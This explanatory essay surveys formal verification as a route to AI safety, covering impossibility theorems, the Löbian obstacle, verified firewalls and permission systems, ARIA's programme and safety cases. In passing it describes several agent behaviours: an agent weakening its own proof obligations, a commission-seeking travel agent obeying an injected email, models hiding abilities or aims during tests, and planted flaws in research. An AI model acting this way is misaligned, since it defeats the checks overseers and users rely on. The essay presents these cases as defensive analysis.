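Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version, and asks whether a program keeps its safety status, meaning that a safe program stays safe and an unsafe one stays unsafe. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no procedure can answer this question for every program. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) reaches a related result, that there can be no universal certifier of self-improvements.

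The theorem does not support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that, even if people know a system is safe now, no algorithm can tell in advance whether its next version will be safe unless the system's behaviour has stopped changing. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the update deletes every answer except one. If the current version is safe, the next is certain to be unsafe, so prediction is trivial. The theorem still holds in this example only because it also covers programs whose current safety is unknown, and nobody can determine whether each of those programs is safe.

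For some other update rules, the conclusion is correct. Suppose a program counts as safe if it answers the first question on a list harmlessly, and each update removes that question from the list. Knowing that the current version is safe then gives no information about the next, and no procedure can predict for every program whether the next version will be safe.

A system can also keep changing under a permanent guarantee. For example, if a charger rewrites its charging schedule every night but cannot alter the check that stops charging above 47 degrees, the original proof by induction covers every version it will produce. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem no longer applies if engineers restrict the permitted changes, but points out that this reduces the system's ability to improve itself.

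The paper's claim that only "narrow" AI can have a lasting certificate also depends on an unusual definition of "narrow". A system counts as narrow once its behaviour stops changing, so a frozen model would be narrow even if it could do every office job.

### Who checks the supervisor

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a chain of AI systems, each supervising the one below it, can never produce a safety certificate. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches will miss some violations. An equally capable supervisor is itself a general AI and needs its own supervisor, so the system at the top of the chain is always uncertified.

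The proof assumes that every supervisor keeps modifying itself, but operators can prevent this. The argument about weak supervisors applies to supervisors that judge a system by its behaviour on a limited set of inputs, and not to a small, frozen proof checker, because a proof covers every input.

Gumbau Mezquita's objection is stronger against supervision that doesn't use proofs. In a method called debate, for instance, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, who may be a person. If the judge overlooks a subtle flaw, another equally fallible judge may overlook it too.

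### A question that Alice cannot answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that, under very strict definitions, an AI system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is generally intelligent only if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

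Their simplest example is a program that gives its own code to the AI system and asks whether the program always halts. If the system answers yes, the program loops forever, and otherwise it halts. A safe system can never answer yes, because that answer would be false. The program therefore halts, and anyone who assumes that the system is safe can prove this in a few lines, so people can solve a problem that the system cannot. Retraining the system to handle this program does not help, because someone can write a new program that runs the retrained system.

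Humans also fail this test. Suppose Alice never says anything false, and a program loops forever if Alice says that it halts, and otherwise halts. Bob can see that the program halts, but Alice can never say so, because saying it would make it false. By this definition, Alice lacks general intelligence no matter how capable she is.

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version in which safety only requires the system's stated probabilities to be within 25 percentage points of the truth. They acknowledge that a system could be safe, trusted and generally intelligent in looser senses that are still useful. Their result limits the answers a safe system can give about certain programs that refer to it. This limit does not make the system dangerous, since answering "don't know" is harmless here.

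Floridi's conjecture that certainty times scope never exceeds a constant k would be a much broader limit, because it does not depend on programs that refer to themselves. But Floridi adds that k is less than 1, which makes the formula implausible. Scope is a length in bits, so a system with a scope of 1,000 bits would have to fail more than 99.9% of the time on its worst input. Floridi's example of high certainty and low scope is Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs. If Coq's certainty is close to 1, its scope would have to be about one bit or less, too little to describe the proofs it accepts.

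The trade-off may still hold in a looser form. Floridi suspects that it is a pattern found in practice rather than a theorem, and suggests that evaluators report both how much a system covers and how reliable it is. On this view, regulators should set a manageable level of risk for self-driving cars instead of demanding that they never have an accident.

### Testing the Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the boldest claim, that five independent mathematical arguments rule out safe, highly capable AI. It starts from the reasonable premise that more capable systems can do more harm and so must be more reliable, but its arguments have serious gaps.

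One argument is geometric. Yao claims that safe neural networks have "measure zero", meaning that they take up no volume in the space of possible weight settings, so training would almost never find one. In the proof, Yao argues that a small change to the weights can always push a network below the required safety margin, but also states that the margin varies continuously with the weights. If a network has twice the required margin, every sufficiently small change leaves it safe, so safe networks do take up some volume.

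Yao's own experiment also supports this. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372%) met the safety threshold of less than a 1% probability of causing harm. If such policies had measure zero, a random sample would almost certainly contain none. They were rare in this sample, but training searches for good policies instead of drawing them at random.

In another calculation, Yao assumes that only one policy is safe, which makes safe policies look even rarer. If the charger reads whole degrees from 0 to 50, there are 2⁵¹ possible rules for when to charge, and Yao's assumption would make one of them safe, or about one in two million billion. In fact, a rule only has to idle at 48, 49 and 50 degrees to be safe, so one in eight is safe. Yao also argues that real safety rules contain too much information for a neural network to store. A limit on a battery's temperature can be written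 in one line, though the argument might hold for every law and custom in the world.

Yao is right that verification can be extremely hard in the worst case. One can turn any logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables, and no known method can check all such formulas quickly. Yao argues that the worst case matters because a capable AI will look for rare failures. This is a good reason to cover the worst input, which a proof already does. But the difficulty comes from the worst policy, and engineers can choose a different policy or reject one they cannot check.

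The remaining arguments concern training. Yao argues that a system needs more than a million examples, on average, to encounter a one-in-a-million disaster. This is correct if the system learns only from random experience, but engineers can also simulate disasters or write rules against them. Yao also claims that training for capability generally makes a system less safe, because learning broad patterns makes it gradually lose rare exceptions. This may happen in some systems, but Yao does not prove that it happens in general.

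This view rests on what Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox. People use machine learning because they cannot list every rule for behaving well, yet they would need such a list to produce the training examples that make a system safe. This is a problem for anyone who wants a complete guarantee of good behaviour, but it matters much less when a separate controller enforces a few limits that people can state, such as a robot's minimum distance from a wall.

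### Trusting a successor

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T. Researchers say that agents "tile" when each one builds a successor that keeps the same goals or properties. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes how Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied such a sequence of agents in 2013 and ran into a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

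The agent does not know which actions its successor will take, only that each will have a proof of safety in T. To approve the successor, it therefore has to prove that whatever T proves safe really is safe. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the agent from proving this, even though the agent already relies on T for its own actions.

By Löb's theorem, if a proof system T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", T also proves φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can therefore show that its own proofs of a statement are reliable only when it can already prove the statement. Let φ be "this action is safe". If an agent could prove in T that its successor's safety proofs in T are always correct, T would prove that every possible action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

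Löb's proof uses a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then φ". If T proves L, it can also prove that it has proved L, and combining this with L gives a proof of φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that if it proves L, it also proves φ. Suppose T also proves that if it proves φ, then φ is true. It can then conclude that if it proves L, φ is true. This is what L means, so T has proved L, and φ follows.

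The agent can get around this by reasoning in a stronger system that assumes T is right, which lets it approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can approve only agents that use a still weaker system, so each generation has less reasoning power than the last, whereas self-improvement is supposed to increase it.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. The successor finds a plan and a proof, and the original agent checks that proof before carrying out the plan, so it never has to trust all of the successor's reasoning in advance. In a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean protecting the code that approves actions from changes. A comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for researchers to work on tiling, similarly favours keeping a "fixed meta level" while the rest of the AI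 becomes very powerful. The protected code cannot improve itself, but a proof checker may not need to.

Other researchers want to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves in this way, and offers weaker logics that avoid this. The 2013 paper also replaces "provable" with "assertible", a notion for which a formal system can affirm its own soundness.

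Agents could also rely on probabilities instead of proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their own properties. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a method for estimating quantities from incomplete arguments could plausibly trust itself, because later arguments can overturn its estimates. This would also make the estimates weaker than proofs.

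Current self-modifying agents do not prove that their changes are safe. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe coding agents that edit their own code and favour changes that raise their scores on programming tests. The researchers found that these scores poorly predict even how well an agent will go on improving itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* noted in 2014 that AI had succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, so real systems are unlikely to act only on proofs. The obstacle matters mainly for people who want to build agents that do.

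### Designing for a proof

Omohundro responds to the impossibility results by arguing that people do not need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their own systems to be verifiable. A programmer can avoid loops with no clear end, limit what each part may do, and write the invariant alongside the code. The program that runs Q and then opens the safe is hard to judge only because it runs an arbitrary program first, and a designer who wants a proof can leave that instruction out.

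Operating systems already use this approach. Pérez-Acle mentions eBPF, which lets people add small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Programmers can often rewrite a rejected program in a form the verifier accepts. Pérez-Acle proves more generally that a gatekeeper can do its job whenever a checkable list includes every program the gatekeeper must admit and no forbidden ones. The list need not include every other safe program.

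Changing the rule to one that is easier to check can also help. A finite record can show that a program published a signed approval before its first action, but not that the program will never do something harmful. The approval rule gives less assurance of safety, because someone may have approved a harmful action.

The main drawback of this approach is that it blocks safe and useful work. Pérez-Acle measured this in very small machines, using the crudest possible list, which admitted a machine only if it had no forbidden actions. The list included 71.9% of safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A better verifier would reject fewer safe machines, and these figures cannot be extrapolated to real AI systems. But the more varied a system's work is, the more often its best plan may be one that nobody has yet proved safe.

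A self-modifying system can go through the same check after every change, since each new version is a fixed program. Gumbau Mezquita warns that a new version runs uncertified if it starts work before the verifier has finished. Operators can avoid this by pausing the system or keeping the old version in service until the new one passes. The wait is longer if the verifier is slow or the system changes often, and a company whose rivals skip the wait will be tempted to do the same.

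Repeated checks also need to be very reliable, because a small risk in each approved version adds up over many versions. A sound proof for each version would avoid this build-up, but only while its assumptions hold. A new version may have abilities that the world model does not describe, and engineers must then extend the model before they can trust another proof.

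## The view that proof should secure the software and hardware around AI

A proof about what an AI system does in the world needs a new world model whenever the system gains new abilities. Some researchers would therefore prove properties of the software and hardware around the AI model instead of the model itself. People designed these parts to follow exact rules, so engineers can describe them far more completely than they can describe a virus or a conversation. An AI model can also act only through these parts, since it needs a chip to run on, a network connection to send a message, and someone's permission to spend money.

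| Part | Example of something to prove | Example of a harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | No program can read another's memory without permission | A program with permission misuses what it reads |
| Firewall | Only approved computers can exchange data | An approved computer sends a harmful message |
| Inference software, which runs the model | Every response comes from the model the company named | The named model gives dangerous advice |
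| Chip | Every instruction does what the manual describes | Someone tampers with the finished chip |
| Permissions | An agent never spends more than its budget | The agent wastes the budget |
| Code that AI writes | No input makes the program crash | The program runs smoothly and gives a wrong answer |

None of these properties depends on how capable the AI model is. A proof that no program can read another's memory covers every program, from a chess game to a system that invents new training methods. The main attraction of this view is that the scope of such a guarantee can stay the same while AI improves.

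The strength of the guarantee may still have to rise, because a more capable attacker is better at finding assumptions that fail. In 2014, researchers showed that a program can alter data it has no permission to access. The program reads nearby rows of a memory chip more than a hundred thousand times in quick succession, until electrical interference flips a bit. A proof about an operating system normally assumes that memory keeps its contents, so it does not rule out this attack. Engineers have to use memory that resists the attack or include the interference in the model of the hardware that the proof uses.

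### Accepting a proof from a stranger

Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while. If a stranger suggests 83 and 97, one multiplication is enough to check the answer, whether or not the stranger is honest.

Proof checkers rely on the same difference between finding and checking. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which must be an axiom, a definition, or something that follows from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules, such as "from A, and from 'if A then B', conclude B". The checker only has to compare each step with the rules, so it can be a program small enough for people to examine closely, even when the proof is enormous.

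In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models and would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code.

The most extreme example is Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checkers accepted it before anyone had read it, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). A person reading one line every two seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than three years to finish.

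People still have to read the theorem statement in a machine-checked proof file. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 such files from OpenAI did not state the theorem given in the accompanying paper.

Stating what software should do usually takes far more than the few lines needed to state a famous theorem. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a cryptography project in which people spent most of their effort on the statements and definitions, over dozens of rounds of review. A full cryptographic protocol can require people to audit a thousand lines of Lean. The team still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

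### From two lines a day to millions

The operating-system kernel seL4 shows how much work proofs used to take. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its 8,700 lines of C code needed a 200,000-line proof that took 20 person-years. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and about two lines of verified C per person per working day. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of eight lines of proof to one of code for CompCert, a verified compiler, and attributes the scarcity of verified software to the amount of work required.

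The Linux kernel, which runs most servers, has more than 30 million lines. Verifying all of it at seL4's rate would take about 69,000 person-years, and probably more, since Linux was not designed to be verified.

AI has made this work much faster. According to slides that Lean's developers published in June 2026, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified part of Move, a programming language for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. The proof is 39,000 lines long and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and filled in routine cases, but Sergey had to supply the new ideas. One of them, about how to reason across function calls, took two days.

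Three months later, Claude needed much less help with a far larger proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the Claude agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform built for collaborative proofs.

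The run produced about six billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model writes. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that they would cost $300,000 at the list price of a similar model. Anthropic's own cost was presumably lower. The human project to formalise the same theorem had a five-year grant of £1 million.

Claude could follow a published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody has written out why a typical piece of software is correct. Proofs about software do tend to need fewer deep ideas, though. They mostly consist of a very large number of tedious cases, which an AI can work through without getting bored.

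### Every input under 64 megabytes

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, tried this on ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Many other programs rely on such libraries for tasks like opening images or unpacking files, so one flaw can expose all of them. The researchers argue that finding and patching bugs is no longer an adequate defence, because AI can now easily find and exploit them.

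Writing a specification for each library would have taken a long time, so the researchers started from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs "fuzz tests", which send a program generated inputs, such as damaged image files, and check whether it crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library.

The researchers turned the expected result of each test into a statement about every input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without crashing, failing an assertion (a check written into the code) or making a memory-safety error. Attackers often use such errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the proper area of memory, to take over a computer. The number of possible inputs has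 more than 150 million digits, so a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of them.

Claude produced proofs for 239 entry points in a few weeks, and the kernel of Rocq, the proof checker formerly called Coq, accepted them. Smith (2026) gives their length in the title *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes of a billion lines. Even the lower figure is 900 times the length of seL4's proof. But length is a poor way to compare the two results, because seL4's proof shows that the seL4 kernel does what its specification requires, which is much harder to prove than the absence of crashes.

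A program can run without crashing and still be dangerous. For example, a library that checks digital signatures could accept every forgery and still satisfy the property, unless a programmer had written an assertion against it. The study covered only about two entry points per library, so functions that those entry points never call remain unproved. EconoTimes notes that the libraries may have other bugs.

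The proofs also assume that each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory on a RISC-V processor, and that Linux behaves as a mathematical model describes. RISC-V is a simpler design than x86, which most servers and many personal computers use. A compiler turns the same source code into different instructions for each design, so a proof about the RISC-V version does not strictly cover the x86 one. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a whole x86 program running on Linux. Leip believes it is the first such proof published.

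Both projects proved things about the compiled program because that is what the computer runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler, and one model of the processor works for every programming language. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) instead used agents to copy the functions of CPython, the program that runs nearly all Python code, into Lean line by line. The agents tested the copies against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, then proved theorems about the copies. If a copy differs from the original on an untested input, the theorem may not hold for the original. The work still led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

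Claude also found bugs, including some that had gone unnoticed for years. Trying and failing to prove that a program never crashes often reveals that it can. Claude patched the bugs, but a proof about a patched library gives no guarantee to people who still run the old version. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for code that needed no changes, the specifications that Claude could not prove, and some of the components that users have to trust. Anyone can run the checker on the published proofs.

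Theorem had already used another source of ready-made specifications. Its *lf-lean* describes 1,276 verified translations into Lean, which would have taken an estimated two and a half person-years to verify by hand. A program was able to write the specifications because a translation is correct if it means the same as the original. AI has therefore made proofs easiest to produce where somebody has already settled what "correct" means. A new program that controls an AI agent's access to a laboratory has no original to check it against.

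Keles wants people to name the exact properties proved about software instead of calling it "formally verified". When a proof took years, experts staked their reputations on it and reviewers studied it, so readers could assume the property was worth proving. That assumption is less safe now that almost anyone can request a proof. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) illustrates that even specialists' work needs scrutiny.

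### Which model is answering

Dickson objected that people using a chatbot over the internet cannot see the computer that answers them. A service that relays questions to an AI company could secretly use a cheaper model, or an attacker could change the answer on its way back. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic solution.

The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one particular model. With each response, it then sends a proof that this model produced the response. The proof is a zkSNARK, which people can check without repeating the whole computation or seeing the model's weights, the numbers set in training. This method relies on cryptography, whereas Ammann's answer to Dickson relied on a secure chip that somebody has to manufacture honestly.

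Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help inspectors check whether companies are keeping to limits on the pace of AI development. But a valid proof shows only which model gave the answer, so it would be just as valid if the answer were instructions for making a poison.

### ARIA stops a competition

ARIA, the British agency that set out to build a working example of guaranteed safe AI, has moved towards this narrower aim. In November 2025, it cancelled a competition to select a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. Dalrymple, then programme director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues they would more likely than not reject every team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop at once, and the chief executive agreed that they should.

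This was because general-purpose models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected and seemed likely to acquire most of the necessary skills soon without ARIA's funding. The agency therefore decided to build better tools for them to use.

Ammann, who had become programme director by May 2026, set out the new plan in a second programme thesis. It moves the £18 million meant for training AI into tools for modelling and proof. It also drops the original goal of helping to build an international consensus that powerful AI should run only behind a verified gatekeeper. Ammann now thinks such a consensus is less likely to come in time, so the programme aims to make society better able to withstand AI-related dangers, starting with cyberattacks.

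Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals over private wires, but many of these connections now cross the public internet, where attackers can reach them. There is some evidence that proofs help against such attacks. In the US defence research agency DARPA's HACMS programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

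The new tools are meant for large groups of AI agents. Agents would keep their models, specifications and proofs in a shared database that accepts a theorem only if its proof passes the checker. For machines controlled by a neural network, the agents would search for certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. For example, if friction reduces the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl whenever it moves, the ball must eventually come to rest. The energy function is the certificate that proves this, without anyone having to calculate the ball's path. A power grid has no obvious quantity like this, so an AI system would search for one and a small program would check that it always falls.

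Ammann wants part of the programme to study how a small human team can review specifications and assumptions when AI agents work far faster than people can read. ARIA plans to give its tools away, partly so that AI companies will train models on them. Dalrymple expects a proof to be a better training target than a set of tests, because a program that only returns the tests' expected answers will not satisfy a specification that covers every case.

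### A travel agency that must prove every booking

Permissions are the part of an AI agent's surroundings that users deal with most directly. A user can tell an agent to spend no more than 2,000 euros, but the instruction cannot force it to comply. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose requiring the agent to prove that each action keeps to an agreement before the action can happen.

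Their example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent, which works for the agency. Both sides sign a contract with three conditions that must hold at every moment:

- The agent has committed at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- Nobody except the consulate has received the passport.
- Every booked hotel has a rating of at least 7 out of 10.

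The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through tools that the Airlock controls. Each time the agent tries to use a tool, the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove by combining the contract with a description of everything the tool might do. The agent writes a proof, and the Airlock carries out the action only if a small checker accepts it.

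Suppose the agent has already committed 900 euros and wants to book another hotel for up to 1,100. It can prove that the total will be at most 2,000 whether the booking succeeds or fails. It could not prove this for a booking of up to 1,150 euros, because the total could reach 2,050. Induction shows, as in the battery proof, that the conditions always hold. Because the agent proves one action at a time, it can change its plans as it goes, unlike the charger.

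In the paper's illustration, a misbehaving agent tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. It has no rating for the hotel, so it cannot prove the third condition. It asks for a rating and gets a 5. Asking again does not help, because the Airlock keeps the first answer. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger, and the Airlock blocks this too. It can do so without recognising the email as an attack, because no valid proof exists for sending the passport there.

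The Airlock also protects the agency. It holds the agency's 300-euro fee from the start and pays it when the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa. The payment does not need the family's approval, so they cannot refuse to pay for finished work. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock returns the money to the family.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for every possible agent, including a hostile one. The agent cannot weaken what it has to prove, because the Airlock writes the statement and accepts no unproved assumptions. Philipp's agent did weaken what it had to prove, when it had the prover assume some of its obligations instead of proving them.

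The family and the agency still have to trust the checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of the tools. If a hotel charges more than the agreed maximum, the family can lose more than 2,000 euros even though every proof was correct. They also have to trust the AI model that produces the ratings from reviews and photographs. The contract treats these ratings as true, so a hotel with convincing fake reviews could get an 8. The paper covers only one agent under one contract, and leaves open what happens when thousands of agents make bookings in the same small town, even if each keeps its contract.

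### Harm that every rule permits

The travel agency's agent can also cheat the family without breaking the contract. If two hotels cost the same but one is rated 9 and the other 7, the agent can book the lower-rated hotel because that hotel pays a commission. The family could add a condition against this, but only if they thought of it beforehand.

More capable agents have more ways to do harm through actions the rules allow. An agent with permission to send email can deceive the people who read it, and an agent with permission to do research can leave a subtle flaw in its results. A verified operating system and firewall would not prevent either, because neither agent breaks a rule. The rules can also be wrong. A misconfiguration left Claude models connected to the internet during cybersecurity tests, and a verified firewall with the same mistake in its settings would not have helped.

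Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds argues that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so companies will keep using learned models for those tasks and someone will have to deal with the risks. This is a strong objection to plans to use verified tools instead of general AI. It is weaker against verifying the software and hardware around a model, because a company can do that and keep the model. But this leaves the model's own decisions unproved, so other safety work is still necessary.

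Ammann partly agrees. The thesis lists as an open question how much AI can help with proofs if the models are not well aligned, meaning that they do not reliably pursue what their users intend. Such a model could still suggest a specification with a gap, and a tired reviewer might approve it.

Verified software and hardware can still make it easier to ensure that the model itself is safe enough, because a model whose permissions block most harmful actions can fail more often at the same level of risk. This helps most with harms that people can define exactly, such as overspending or reading a forbidden file, and least with deception and bad advice.

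### Whether cheap proof arrives in time

AI has made it easier both to attack software and to prove things about it. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without reporting it, and others had only just been told of theirs, but finding flaws still seems to have become much faster than fixing them.

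A proof does not remove this delay. If Claude has to change a library to make it provable, the library's maintainers must still accept the change, and developers whose programs use the library must update to the new version. The proof also needs updating when the code changes. AI can do much of that work, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who would have to learn what the proof covers before they could maintain its specification.

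Large programs will probably take longest to verify. astrangeattractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and making a definite plan to get the results adopted. Programs of over a million lines are riskier. Progress since then has been quick but uneven. Andrews and Zhang's agents wrote 613,318 lines of Lean about Python but had covered only 16% of Python by November.

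AI companies have begun to apply these methods to the software that runs their own agents. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had an AI model formalise a toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they don't think it settles whether the toolkit is correct, because someone still has to choose the right specification and model. That choice now takes more effort than the proofs do.

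ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann expects its most important applications to come after that. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, very capable systems will be in use while most of the world's software is still unproved. A verified boundary around an AI company's own computers could be ready much sooner. The company can install a verified firewall without getting thousands of volunteers to agree, and the firewall can be a small program even if the data centre behind it runs millions of lines of unproved code. But the company will want the firewall to let the model's answers through, and the firewall cannot distinguish good answers from harmful ones.

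## The view that evidence of every kind should rise with capability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers have long written them, and AI developers now publish similar arguments about their models. Supporters of safety cases want companies to combine proofs with every other kind of evidence they can get, and to hold all of it to a higher standard as their systems become more capable. A company with a verified firewall, for example, still has to decide whether the model behind it is safe enough for people to use.

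### A pump on one hospital ward

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, say that a safety case usually consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Lee and colleagues list formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, which also include experiments, expert opinion and data from systems in use.

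Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to control the painkiller pumps on one ward. A small program, the limiter, sits between the AI system and each pump and cuts any order above 5 milligrams an hour down to 5. Engineers prove that the limiter never passes on a higher rate, whatever the AI system orders. But too little of the drug can harm a patient as well as too much, so the hospital needs to support other claims too.

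| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The pump never receives an order above 5 milligrams an hour | Proof about the limiter |
| Five milligrams an hour is safe for every patient on this ward | Judgement of the hospital's pharmacists |
| The pump delivers the rate it receives | Bench tests |
| Nurses notice too low a rate before it does harm | Records of their checks |

The proof rules out an overdose only when combined with the pharmacists' judgement and the bench tests. The argument linking the claims can also be wrong. For example, if someone loads the wrong drug, all four claims can be true and the patient may still die. Safety engineers call such a reason for doubt a defeater. The hospital has to answer it, perhaps with a barcode scanner and evidence that the scanner works.

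Invented numbers can illustrate how much the proof contributes. The AI system orders a dangerously high rate in one treatment in 1,000 and a dangerously low rate equally often, and nurses miss one in 100 of these mistakes. Two treatments in 100,000 would then do harm without the limiter, and one in 100,000 with it. The proof has halved the risk. All the remaining harm comes from low rates, so a second proof about the limiter would achieve nothing, and the hospital would do better to buy an alarm.

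If the hospital later installs a more capable AI system, the proof about the limiter still holds, because it covers every possible order. But the nurses' records may no longer apply. The new system might make fewer mistakes but explain its orders so persuasively that nurses stop questioning them. The hospital would have to collect new records.

### Why AI cases go out of date

An aircraft's safety case changes little until engineers change the design. Lee and colleagues explain that an AI system's case is less stable because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and because a new prompt or further training can change its behaviour. The supplier might also update the model without telling the hospital that uses it.

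Engineers also often lack an agreed right answer to test against, so they compare the system with whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues apply their method to a system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. A developer of such a system may be able to show only that it does no worse than officials, whose judgement nobody has certified. That may be enough for ranking bids, but no such comparison is possible for tasks that people have never done.

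The hospital also cannot write the whole case by itself, since it knows little about how the model works. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through a similar situation, in which a fictional robot maker wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They conclude that customers would benefit from a safety case for the general-purpose model, which they could build into their own safety cases, but that AI developers do not supply one. They also point out that if the robot maker discovers that the agent is untrustworthy and switches it off, the agent's code will still be running in robots that customers have already bought.

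### When "it can't" stops being true

While a model lacks the skill to copy itself to outside computers, its developer can easily argue that it won't do so. Testers ask it to try, and it fails. This is an inability argument, and it is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the model's goals or how well the company guards its network.

The argument that a model lacks the skill to cause harm no longer holds once the model acquires that skill. The developer must then show either that safeguards would stop an attempt to cause harm or that the model is not disposed to make one. Both are harder to show. Safeguards must work against models that become more capable with each release. Evidence about dispositions comes mostly from watching how a model behaves, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during it.

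A developer can estimate when an inability argument will expire. Suppose a harmful project would take a skilled person 40 hours, a model can manage 4-hour tasks, and the length of task it can manage doubles every four months. The model would reach 40 hours after about 3.3 doublings, or 13 months. If progress becomes twice as fast, the argument will last less than seven months, and a company that reviews its safety cases once a year will rely on it for months after it has failed. The argument will also fail sooner if the model can do part of the project and leave the rest to a human accomplice.

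The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on all these kinds of argument. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm without anyone noticing), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Using several arguments is sensible because one may hold when another fails, but it helps less if the same fault undermines several at once. For example, a model that could reliably tell tests from real use might conceal both its abilities and its aims.

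Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on that report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, which are programs that screen what people ask a model and what it answers. The company then revised its earlier assessment of that risk. A safety case that relied on the classifiers would have looked sound throughout the gap.

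### Six reviewers try to break DeepMind's case

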